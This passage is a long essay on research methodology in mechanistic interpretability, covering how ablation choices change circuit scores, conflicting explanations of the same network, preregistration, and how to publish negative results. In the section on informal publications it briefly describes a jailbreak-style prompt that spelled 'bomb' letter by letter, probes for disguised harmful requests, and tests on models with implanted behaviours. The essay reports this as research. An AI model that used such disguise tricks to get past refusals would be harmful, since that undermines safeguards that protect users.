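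Smaller details also changed the score. It was higher when the averages for mean ablation came from more prompts, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. It also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on how the researchers combined results across prompts. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as the original researchers did, gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. In practice, this second method gave substantially higher scores, with some prompts above 10,000%, presumably because the percentage becomes very large when the full model has almost no preference.

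Seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms, including the original IOI study, each used a different combination of ablation choices. None of the choices was obviously wrong, and nothing suggests that anyone picked them to improve a score.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several circuits under different ablations. Its scale sets the full model at 1 and a fully ablated model at 0, so the scores aren't comparable with the 87%. The docstring task in the table is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

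| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 |
| Docstring, found by an automated search | 0.729 | 0.918 |

On the docstring task, the circuit found by hand is closer to the full model under mean ablation, but the one found automatically is closer under resample ablation. A paper comparing the two could present either as better by reporting only one of these results.

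Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Under resample ablation, it did so on 91.2% and 40.6%. Which method makes the circuit look more faithful therefore depends on whether GPT-2 answered correctly. GPT-2 rarely fails at this task, so an average over all prompts hides the circuit's low agreement on errors. Adding 63 omitted combinations of head and text position to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

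### Why the ablations give different numbers

Mean ablation deletes whatever varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation also keeps what they share, but adds information from another prompt, which can push the model towards a specific wrong answer. Zero ablation deletes everything, including things the model needs on every prompt.

One circuit in the 2024 study shows the difference. It recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When the researchers ablated the whole model by averaging, it got 33% right, the same as random guessing. When they ablated it by resampling, it got 0% right, because the inserted activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. Both numbers are correct for a model that has lost its information about the athlete, but resampling also gave the model false information. Treating 0% as the score for guessing would overrate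 every circuit tested with resample ablation.

Some researchers think the disagreement disappears once the question is clear enough. One forum commenter suggested that every well-posed question has a correct ablation, and that zero ablation is the right one for asking how a model produces a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed, having concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits the IOI task if it includes deciding that a name should come next, while mean ablation over similar sentences is better if the task starts after that decision. Another commenter pointed out that averaging over ordinary web text would work about as well as zero ablation for that first question, so a paper that reports "mean ablation" without naming the texts omits essential information.

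This view is right about what each ablation measures, but it understates how hard the choice is. Most groups begin with a vague question, such as "which parts do this task?", and make it precise only after seeing some results. By then they know which version of the question gives the more favorable answer.

### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can also disagree when they study the same weights in the same model. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Given two permutations of five objects, the network had to find the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

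Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network uses representations, which assign each permutation a matrix so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and came to what they called "completely different conclusions". They found that nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of permutations called a coset. One such family contains every permutation that puts a given object in a given position.

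A neuron can use these families to check whether the combined permutation belongs to one of them. In an example from Stander and colleagues, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on its family. The two numbers cancel only if the combined permutation is in the target family. If they add up to 6, the neuron is active, and the network can rule that family out. If they add up to −6, the neuron outputs zero because it can't output negative numbers, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to cover that case. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

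A third group, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), then found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both accounts described the individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. They report that the matrices do exist, but the network uses them only to shuffle a small set of points. For permutations of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron's input depends only on where one of these points lands along a single line, so it can take only a few values, which explains the cosets. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, and together these neurons give the correct permutation the highest score.

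Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input would also give the accuracy, but a program that uses a correct explanation should need less computation. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

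This is strong evidence for the combined account in those 45% of networks. For the others the result is inconclusive, since a weak guarantee may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the network follows it only loosely. Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards unifying the earlier accounts. The case also shows why it is useful to publish a disagreement before anyone can resolve it. Stander and colleagues compared their work in detail with the earlier study, so the next group knew which two accounts it had to reconcile.

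### Different inputs and levels of detail

Other work shows that circuits also depend on the inputs used to find them and on how finely researchers divide up the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. They used five sets of tokens that differed only in how common they were in the model's training data. For each set, they extracted three circuits from each of five models, 75 in total.

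Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search returns one of many equivalent circuits each time. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which could easily have been reported as evidence of specialised mechanisms. But connections found only for one set of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the core that most sets shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Circuits also differed between repeated searches on the same set.

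As a positive control for this negative result, they trained small networks to follow two rules that did rely on different components, and their tests detected the difference. They calculated that the main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Very small specialisations could therefore exist, and so could differences inside individual components, which they did not test.

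Scoring a circuit with every outgoing connection from its components, instead of only the connections that the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. The same choice produced the difference between the 87% and 150% results for the IOI circuit, although here the looser test inflated accuracy.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits built from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers with circuits built from single neurons, across six tasks and five models. They measured how much of the circuit for one example recurs across other examples of the same task, and how much more performance on a task drops when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of other tasks.

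| Circuit made of | Typical share that recurs across examples | Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of whole components are stable but hardly specific to their task, while circuits of neurons are specific but change from one example to the next. A group that measured only one of these properties would recommend the kind of circuit that did better on it.

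Those figures come from one method of finding circuits, but Li and Subramani also tried a second. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The contrast between components and neurons held for both methods, however, and Li and Subramani report that it held under both mean and zero ablation. A conclusion that holds across such changes deserves more confidence than any particular circuit diagram.

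### How a favourable choice goes unnoticed

Suppose the politeness group claims that its model uses the information in the politeness direction to decide how to reply. The group has decided that an effect of at least 5 percentage points matters. It tries four methods with 800 messages per condition, and compares each with a random change of the same size.

| Method | Polite replies after the real change | Polite replies after the random change | Effect (90% interval), in points | Supports the claim? |
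|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 78% | 79% | 1 (−2 to 4) | No |
| Resample ablation | 78% | 78% | 0 (−3 to 3) | No |
| Patching from polite messages into rude ones | 22% | 21% | 1 (−2 to 4) | No |
| Zero ablation | 56% | 77% | 21 (17 to 25) | Apparently |

The group starts with mean ablation and finds almost no effect. Someone suspects that the average came from too few messages, so they try resample ablation. When that fails too, they wonder whether the politeness of a message is hard to transfer, and try patching. Then a colleague points out that several published studies used zero ablation. It gives an effect of 21 points, far above the random baseline, and the group stops looking. They write in the paper that "following earlier work, we use zero ablation". This is true, but the group chose its method by its result, probably without noticing.

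The group could notice the problem by asking what it would have done if it had tried zero ablation first. It would have published the 21 points without questioning the method and might not have run the other three.

The 21 points aren't a statistical accident either, so correcting for multiple tests would not remove them. In this invented model, every message, polite or rude, has a large value along the direction, and later layers need that value to work normally. Zero ablation removes it, while the other methods keep it and change only what differs between messages. The model therefore depends on the large value that all messages share, but not on information about politeness.

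### What to publish

The group should name its primary measure before running anything, which requires deciding what the claim means. Here the claim concerns information that differs between polite and rude messages, so mean or resample ablation would fit and zero ablation would not. With mean ablation as the primary measure, the group would have to report the claim as refuted for effects of 5 points or more, regardless of the results from the other methods. If the primary measure later proves broken, the group can replace it in a dated amendment that gives the reason and keeps the old result.

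Researchers can name a measure in advance and still choose the wrong one. A group could sincerely choose zero ablation, preregister it and report 21 points. Publishing every measure in one table lets readers see that the other three results disagree. The table should also state what each method estimates, as in this general version.

| Method | What a large effect suggests | What it can miss or confuse |
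|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The behaviour needs something the component writes | That something may be the same on every input |
| Mean ablation | The behaviour needs information that varies across the chosen inputs | The result depends on which inputs went into the average |
| Resample ablation | The behaviour changes when the component carries another input's information | Part of the effect may come from the false information |
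| Patching | The component's information is enough to change the behaviour | Other components may be able to do the same job |

The group should also run every method on a case with a known answer. The correct result may differ between methods, so the group has to work out what each one should find. In the toy model with two redundant components, patching should find each of them, single ablations should find neither, and ablating both should have a large effect. A group that expected every method to find every component would wrongly reject ablation.

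Published tests have made a similar mistake. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examined earlier experiments on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from programs instead of training, so their exact workings were known. One network computed what share of the characters so far were the letter x, and one of its connections carried only information about position. Position is the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves that connection's value unchanged, while zero ablation removes information the network needs. The earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then searched for it with resampling. Their three search methods seemed imperfect, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the ablations matched and two of the methods were changed to test connections instead of whole nodes.

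Finally, the group should narrow its claim to fit every result in the table. For example, it could write: "At layer 12, the model needs a constant value along this direction to reply normally. Changing the politeness information there altered the share of polite replies by less than 5 points." If the inputs had caused the disagreement, the claim would name them instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly limit their claim to connections between components and to effects their test could detect. If the group can't explain a disagreement, it should still publish the table, call the claim inconclusive and describe the experiment most likely to settle it.

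### Specification curves

When there are many analyses, a specification curve is easier to read than a table. It plots the result of every reasonable analysis of one claim, from smallest to largest, left to right. A grid below the plot marks the choices that produced each result, so readers can see whether the finding depends on a particular choice.

The 576 possible analyses of the politeness claim included 32 layers. If the claim concerns layer 12, other layers aren't alternative ways to test it, so 3 positions × 3 kinds of ablation × 2 metrics leave 18 analyses. Suppose they give these effects, with both metrics in percentage points:

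−2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 24.

The curve is nearly flat for twelve analyses and then jumps. The grid would show that the six large effects come from exactly the six analyses that use zero ablation, and that position and metric hardly matter. A paper that reported only the median, 1.5, or only the last value, at the top of the curve, would leave out the jump, which is the most informative part.

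The group can also test the whole curve against chance. It shuffles the polite and rude labels, recomputes the direction, repeats all 18 analyses and records the median. After 500 shuffles, it can see how often a shuffled curve has a median at least as large as the real one. It can't simply count how many of the 18 results are significant, because they use the same messages and tend to rise and fall together, a dependence that shuffling preserves.

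A specification curve has two weaknesses. The first is that somebody has to decide which analyses are reasonable, so a group can dilute an unwelcome effect by adding weak analyses or strengthen a welcome one by leaving them out. Groups can reduce this problem by fixing the list of analyses before running them and giving a reason for every exclusion. The second is that the curve treats all analyses as measuring the same thing. In the toy case with two components, half the curve might come from patching, with large effects, and half from single ablations, with none, which would make the median meaningless. Groups should draw a separate curve for each question and use the table to show how the answers differ.

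### Does reporting everything bury the message?

Many researchers reasonably worry that a paper with four methods and 18 analyses will have no clear message. Readers have limited time, and a group can hide an awkward result among hundreds of others as effectively as by leaving it out, so a long appendix may satisfy a reporting rule without informing anyone.

A paper can publish every measure without giving them all equal space. The abstract can state the primary result and the most important disagreement, the main text can include the results table, and an appendix or repository can hold the rest. Methods that failed their positive controls need only a line saying so. If all the measures agree, one sentence saying so is enough, and it makes the paper more convincing.

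Khemais shows that reporting a disagreement takes little space. In 14 tests, a measure of how strongly components interact cleanly separated the cases that the simplified model predicted well from those it predicted badly. The rule failed on 9 of the 39 cases in a larger set, which included the original 14, but the measure still had a rank correlation of −0.83 with how well the simplified model predicted the network's behaviour. The abstract reports the correlation, the failed separation and the weaker claim in a single sentence. Leaving out the failure would have saved about twenty words but left readers with a cutoff that doesn't work.

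If a claim no longer holds up once readers see the other measurements, it was probably too broad. "The model uses this direction to decide whether to be polite" is easier to remember than the narrower claim about a constant value, but anyone who tried to control the model's politeness with this direction would fail.

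## What should a report contain, and how can outsiders check it?

A refuted or inconclusive claim helps other researchers only if they can tell exactly what the group tested and how it reached its conclusion. Olteanu and colleagues ask whether findings are clear and whether the conclusions follow from them, separately from whether the methods were suitable. If a group runs a sound ablation but records only "politeness direction: didn't work", a year later even the group may not know which layer it tested or whether a larger experiment would be worth running.

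### What to write down

The Mechanistic Validity framework is a website that grades claims about mechanisms inside networks. Its *Verdict* page requires at least five items for a claim graded "disconfirmed". The table compares these items with the ten fields that a usable entry needs.

| Field | What to write | In the framework's minimum list? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The model, layer, inputs and size of effect, in words that an experiment could contradict | Yes |
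| Dates | When the group fixed the plan, ran the test and reached the verdict | No |
| Test and pass mark | The intervention, the number of inputs, the metric, the positive control, and which results would count as support or refutation | No |
| Baseline | What the random version shares with the real one, and how many candidates the group searched | No |
| Result | The estimate and its interval | Partly (the observation, but no interval) |
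| Verdict | Supported, refuted or inconclusive, and for which conditions | Yes (total or limited in scope) |
| Cause | Why the claim failed or why the test settled nothing, even if the answer is "unknown" | Yes (one of three types) |
| What remains valid | The parts of the original claim that the result doesn't touch | Yes |
| What would reopen the question | The result that would make the group change its verdict | No |
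| Files | Code, data, library versions and raw outputs | No |

If a report contains only the framework's five items, readers learn the verdict but can't judge whether the experiment was good enough to justify it. The framework does rightly require researchers to state what remains valid. Many would leave this out, but a refutation usually covers only part of a claim.

### Three types of disconfirmation

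The framework's first type is a failed prediction. For example, a group claims to have found a circuit that makes a model favour men, but the model turns out to have no such preference. The second is an artefact, a finding that disappears under a better method. The third, which the framework calls construct dissolution, is when what the researchers named turns out not to be a separate thing. The framework's example is a "bias circuit" that nobody can distinguish from the circuit for knowledge about gender.

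Recording the type of finding is useful because each type calls for a different response from other researchers. After a failed prediction, they can stop looking for that mechanism. If a result was an artefact, they should check their own data for the same fault. If the "politeness direction" turned out to be the same as a direction for formal language, they would have to define politeness better before testing it again.

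However, grouping artefacts with failed predictions can make an inconclusive claim look refuted. For example, if the politeness group's probe had only learned to detect length, the claim would be inconclusive, but the framework would call it disconfirmed. The framework's list of typical cases includes a claim about induction heads and toxicity that the researchers withdrew over concerns about their method.

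The framework's sample entry concerns the circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence. It classifies the claim that this circuit is sufficient for the task as an artefact of mean ablation, because the score drops under resample ablation. It then lists the surviving claims, that the components are still necessary and that the circuit is still sufficient under mean ablation. That list is a good model for how to report what survives, but the label "artefact" implies that resample ablation is correct and mean ablation is faulty, when the two answer different questions. The entry's scope also gives the model and the task but not whether the ablation removed whole heads or single connections, which matters because the drop in the 2024 retest was clearly significant only for whole heads.

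When researchers revise a disconfirmed claim to fit the new evidence, the framework treats the revision as a new claim. This rule is sensible because editing the old entry instead could gradually turn a refuted claim into a supported one, without readers knowing that the first version had failed.

### A complete entry

In this invented entry, the politeness group repeats its earlier mean ablation with 1,100 messages per condition, the number needed for adequate power, instead of 800.

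| Field | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Chat model M uses the politeness information along direction d at layer 12 to decide how to reply. Removing this information will lower the share of polite replies to polite messages by at least 5 percentage points. |
| Dates | Plan registered 8 June 2026, test run 10 June, verdict 12 June. Repeats entry 9 with new messages. |
| Test and pass mark | Mean ablation of d at the last token of the message, with the average taken over 2,000 polite and rude messages. 1,100 English messages with the ablation and 1,100 others with the baseline. Supported if the whole 90% interval for the drop is above 5 points, refuted if it lies between −5 and 5, otherwise inconclusive. Positive control: removing a quarter of a direction already known to affect tone, on 1,100 further messages. |
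| Baseline | Twenty random directions with the covariance of the layer's activations, each used on 55 messages. Each change has the same length as the real one. Direction and layer chosen on separate messages. Entry 9 tried four methods, and only zero ablation had an effect. |
| Result | 858 polite replies (78%) with the ablation and 869 (79%) with the baseline. Drop of 1 point, 90% interval −1.9 to 3.9. The control lowered the share by 6 points (3 to 9). |
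| Verdict | Refuted for drops of 5 points or more, in model M, at layer 12, under mean ablation, on English messages. |
| Cause | Failed prediction, reason unknown. The information may be redundant, since a new probe trained on the ablated activations still recognised polite messages with 94% accuracy (95% before). |
| What remains valid | Polite and rude messages do differ along d. The model also needs the large value that all messages have along d, because zero ablation cost 21 points in entry 9. |
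| What would reopen the question | A drop of at least 5 points after removing every direction from which a linear probe can read politeness, compared with a random subspace of the same size. A fault in the classifier that scores the replies would also reopen it. Other layers and languages get their own entries. |
| Files | Code, messages, library version and all 3,300 replies, in a public repository. |

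Anyone can check the verdict by comparing two numbers with the pass mark. A reader who thinks a three-point drop would matter can also see that this experiment doesn't rule one out, which they couldn't tell from the word "refuted" alone.

In an inconclusive entry, the field on reopening the question is usually the most useful, because it describes the next experiment. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, gives a good example from AI code review. Kwon compared four set-ups on eight files with planted bugs, running each set-up three times per file. A set-up that reviewed the code twice found the bug in 22 of 24 runs, while one that reviewed it once found it in 14. The usual test gave p = 0.017, but it treated the 24 runs as independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up, the three runs either all found the bug or all missed it, so they were far from independent. A test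 that treated each file as one observation gave p = 0.0625.

Kwon concludes only that this design could not show an effect of the second review, which may still exist. A follow-up would need more files rather than more runs on the same eight. Assuming the better set-up never loses, Kwon calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires 12 files if that set-up wins on 60% of them and 25 if it wins on 30%. Another researcher could use these numbers to plan the follow-up.

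### Preregistration and its limits

The dates in the entry are useful only if the group made its plan before it had results. Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis, the test and the pass mark in a dated document before seeing the data. Readers can then check whether the group switched to zero ablation after the planned test failed, or presented a surprising result as one it had predicted.

Preregistration comes from fields such as medicine, where the data usually don't exist when researchers write the plan. In interpretability, the model is often already on the researcher's computer and the experiment may take ten minutes. A researcher could run it, like the result, and only then register it as a prediction, and outsiders couldn't tell from the date on the plan. A group can make this harder by registering a test on something it can't yet have seen, such as messages that another group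 holds back or a model that hasn't been released.

A plan can also be too vague to decide between explanations. Kwon suspected that a second review helps because the AI reviewer sees another model's list of bugs. In the sealed plan, Kwon predicted that reviewers who saw the list would then beat reviewers who didn't, whereas "similar" results would mean the benefit came from having a second attempt. Reviewers with the list found the bug in 18 of 24 runs, and reviewers without it found the bug in 22. Kwon read these results as "similar" because the difference was not significant, but acknowledged choosing that reading after seeing the data, since the plan never defined the word. A numerical definition would have prevented the problem. Kwon withdrew the claim about the list but did not accept the alternative explanation, because failing to find one cause doesn't establish another.

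Simple record-keeping errors can also undermine a plan. Kwon cited a section of the original preregistration as the source for one of the four set-ups, but later discovered that the section did not exist. The set-up appeared only in an addendum. The final version of another document, with the rules for judging a competing tool, was sealed 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when seven of eight units already had scores. Two earlier versions are lost, so nobody can tell what changed. Kwon no longer claims that this part was preregistered.

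Kwon first defended the document by arguing that it still contained a wrong prediction, which someone rewriting it to suit the results would have removed. Kwon then withdrew this defence as well, because someone could leave the prediction alone and change only the rules. The paper ends with an unusually honest, dated list of such corrections, which also shows how hard it is to keep corrections consistent. According to one entry, a sentence Kwon retracted on 13 September stayed in the paper's title until 18 September.

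Departing from a plan is often reasonable if the paper reports it. In a check of the scoring system, Kwon replaced one of the planned files because it didn't contain enough genuine claims for the test, and shuffled items instead of alternating them as planned. The paper reports both changes and the reason for each, so readers can decide whether either could have favoured the result.

### Timestamps and version control

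A date that a group writes on its own file proves very little, because anyone can change it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, solves half of the problem. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. The group can publish the hash before the experiment and the plan afterwards, so that anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

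The hash doesn't show when the group wrote the plan, so somebody else has to record the date. A registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a frozen copy of the plan and timestamps it. The group can also post the hash on a public forum or send it to a researcher who doubts the claim, as long as the group can't alter the post or message later.

Version control, the software that programmers use to track changes to files, is not a reliable timestamp on its own, though it is often mistaken for one. In Git, the most common system, the dates come from the user's own computer, and the owner of a repository can replace its entire history. But each saved version has an identifier computed from its contents and the previous version's identifier, so changing an old file changes every later identifier. Git therefore becomes good evidence once an outsider has a copy of an identifier, because they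 can detect any later change to that version or the ones before it.

Even a perfect timestamp doesn't show how many plans a group registered. A group could publish hashes of twenty plans, each predicting a different effect that doesn't exist, and later reveal only a plan whose prediction seemed to come true by chance. As with the twenty traits, there would probably be at least one, and that plan would pass every check. Numbering the hashes in a single public list would show that the group never opened the other nineteen.

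Outsiders can't check a paper against records that haven't been released. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, evaluate how well chatbots give emotional support. They describe a ledger of every test, including the failures, and present their preregistered hypotheses in an appendix. They say they will release the data and audit trail when the paper is published. Until then, readers of the preprint have little besides the paper itself to show that the hypotheses came before the results.

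### Do fixed verdict rules work?

All these safeguards assume that rules fixed in advance give more reliable verdicts than judgement afterwards. The best direct evidence comes from brain imaging, not interpretability. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes an analysis and ordinary code determines whether the result may be reported.

The model first writes a plan that names the effect, the data sets, the variables to adjust for and the pass marks. The system locks the plan and computes its hash before reading any outcomes. Code then runs the analysis and applies five checks, which Wei and colleagues call gates:

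- The result must remain significant after correction for every test. The system uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, those in the model's logged history, and those the code actually ran.
- No measured difference between scanners, sites or software may be mixed up with the effect.
- The study must have at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses must agree.
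- The effect must appear again in separate data.

The system confirmed 74 of 289 planned claims and withheld the other 215. Wei and colleagues then tested the claims on data the system had not used to make those decisions. On this data, 25% of the confirmed claims passed all five gates, compared with 3% of the withheld ones. The replication gate alone was passed by 63% of the confirmed claims and 15% of the withheld ones.

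The rules therefore separated better claims from worse ones, but three-quarters of the confirmed claims failed at least one gate the second time. Some of these may still be true, because a claim tested on a smaller data set can fail the power gate even when the effect is real. The 63% figure is probably a better guide to how often the effects themselves held up, and it still means that more than a third didn't.

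In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as comparing patients and healthy people scanned mostly at different sites. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of these, whereas other methods accepted 23 to 38%. Language models acting as judges accepted most of the claims with mismatched sites, even though they had been given evidence of the mismatch. The comparison somewhat favors CONFIRM because the flaws match its gates, such as a rule against mismatched sites. It may do worse on flaws that nobody anticipated.

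Strict rules also reject claims that earlier research supports. The full version of CONFIRM withheld 59% of such claims in the benchmark. Of the withheld claims, 87% had failed to replicate in the second data set, so the published effects may be weaker than people think, or the data sets may be too small to show them. Withheld claims can be either refuted or inconclusive, though the system gives them labels such as "under-powered" or "non-replicated". "Under-powered" clearly means inconclusive, but "non-replicated" could mean either.

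The experiment also gives some evidence that recording the cause of a failure is worth the effort. Wei and colleagues asked a language model to revise the analyses behind the 215 withheld claims. Of the revisions that reached the final data, 7% held up on that data when the model was told only that the claim had failed, 9% when it criticised its own work, and 17% when it was told which gate had failed. One withheld claim was that a fluid-filled part of the brain grows with age. The analysis had ignored the version of the software that processed the scans, which was related to age. After the model was told this, it added the software version to the analysis and the revised claim passed, though the original claim kept its "withheld" verdict.

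An interpretability version of CONFIRM would need different gates, such as a matched baseline, a positive control and replication in a second model. It would also need its own set of deliberately flawed claims, such as circuits found in networks with random weights, to show that the gates catch them.

### Where negative results appear

The large companies often publish such results informally. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One note in the April issue describes a prompt that spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter and asked for instructions. Claude refused, and the researchers used a graph of the model's internal features to find out why. In their earlier paper, features for "making a bomb" had driven refusals, but this graph contained none.

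According to the graph, replacing "make" with "detect" would not change the response, and the model did refuse this harmless question too. But the researchers could not identify the cause of the refusal, because tracing it back through the graph led mostly to "error nodes", which stand for the part of the computation that the features don't capture. This is a good example of how to report a partial failure, because it includes the successful prediction, the unanswered question and the reason the method couldn't answer it.

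The same note warns that some of the feature displays attached to its graphs are misleading because their example texts came from a narrow collection. One feature seemed to be about making bombs, but it was also active on usernames containing "bomb" and on the bomb emoji. Readers who looked only at the displays might have thought, contrary to the note's argument, that the graph contained features for making bombs. The researchers therefore tested two of the features on more varied prompts and included the results in an appendix.

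Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's format for an earlier progress update, which combined small studies, replications and negative results that did not meet its bar for a paper. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the company's best-known negative result in a similar way, as a set of research notes that they did not consider a good fit for a paper. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguise their requests with a trick absent from the detector's training data.

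An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on new tricks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new tricks. To test whether the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real chats, the team trained some of them further on chats, which closed only about half of the gap.

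Smith and colleagues also report what remains valid and what they don't know. The autoencoders had helped them find flaws in their data, such as formatting that gave away the answer. They note that fixing these flaws may have made the ordinary probe look better. They can't say whether the autoencoders missed the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept. They wrote that no individual negative result should change people's minds much, but they gave this line of research a lower priority after several similar results from other groups.

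Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later account of the decision, attributes it to testing autoencoders on practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations, and thinks it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion from that measure. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. The negative result changed how a large team spent its time, although it never became a paper.

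In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at a leading conference, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simpler methods could match several apparent advantages of autoencoders. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to perform better, and according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about the same work, they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Conferences will therefore accept a negative result, at least when it concerns a popular method and the experiments are thorough.

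*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a negative result about tools that Anthropic uses to examine new models. The paper's system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. An AI agent then reads one original conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents can also consult a tool that reads the model's activations. One of these tools is a sparse autoencoder, and the other two describe activations or answer questions about them in ordinary language.

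None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions over reading the conversation alone, across two target models and three families of AI agents. All three had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted behaviour, so they probably weren't broken. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the tools didn't help because their output usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never showed whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

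Karvonen and colleagues also state the limits of their result. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas Anthropic tends to use the tools on more complex ones, such as cheating on a test. Anthropic also uses them to find out what a model knew, which this experiment didn't measure. They conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate those uses, but that a causal claim based on such a tool is only suggestive until someone tests it by intervening. Stating precisely what remains valid is more useful than giving a general verdict on whether the tools work.

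Smaller groups have fewer readers, but they can submit negative results in machine learning to the workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and those in language processing to *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* mentions the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results* and journals that collect reproductions. A workshop paper gives a student a publication to list on a CV, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular circuit is unlikely to look in workshop proceedings.

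### Continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a single platform to deal with this scattering. It argues that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of published work is in chat servers, forum comments and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and others may delete it. On the platform, researchers could attach negative results, failed replications and small corrections to the relevant claims at any time after publication. They could also continue partial results that someone else had abandoned, and the site would record who contributed what.

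The platform would also connect claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. Suppose ten papers assume that a particular direction encodes refusal, and someone shows that it doesn't. The platform would mark the claims that depend on that assumption as doubtful and alert the people who follow them. Lists of good practice would come from the discussions, and anybody could challenge an item by citing an experiment.

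The paper argues, contrary to what some people think, that a method that works in practice still needs checking, because somebody has to define "works" and test whether the definition holds outside the original benchmark. In response to the worry that standards will discourage unusual research, it recommends requiring only the minimum and removing any rule that lacks a good reason.

It warns of the "false sense of rigor" that can come from passing a checklist, and the ten fields above can be abused in the same way. A group could complete all ten with bounds of ±20 points and claim to have refuted that the direction matters, even though the result rules out almost nothing. Reviewers still have to judge whether the pass mark made sense, even when every field is complete.

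The proposal's main weakness is that the platform needs users, and it had none when the paper appeared. Checking somebody else's minor claim takes time and brings little credit. Public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications are meant to help people's careers, as code on GitHub does for programmers. That would require employers and universities to value such work, which a website can't ensure by itself. Until they do, a group can still put its entries in a public repository and link to them from the relevant paper.
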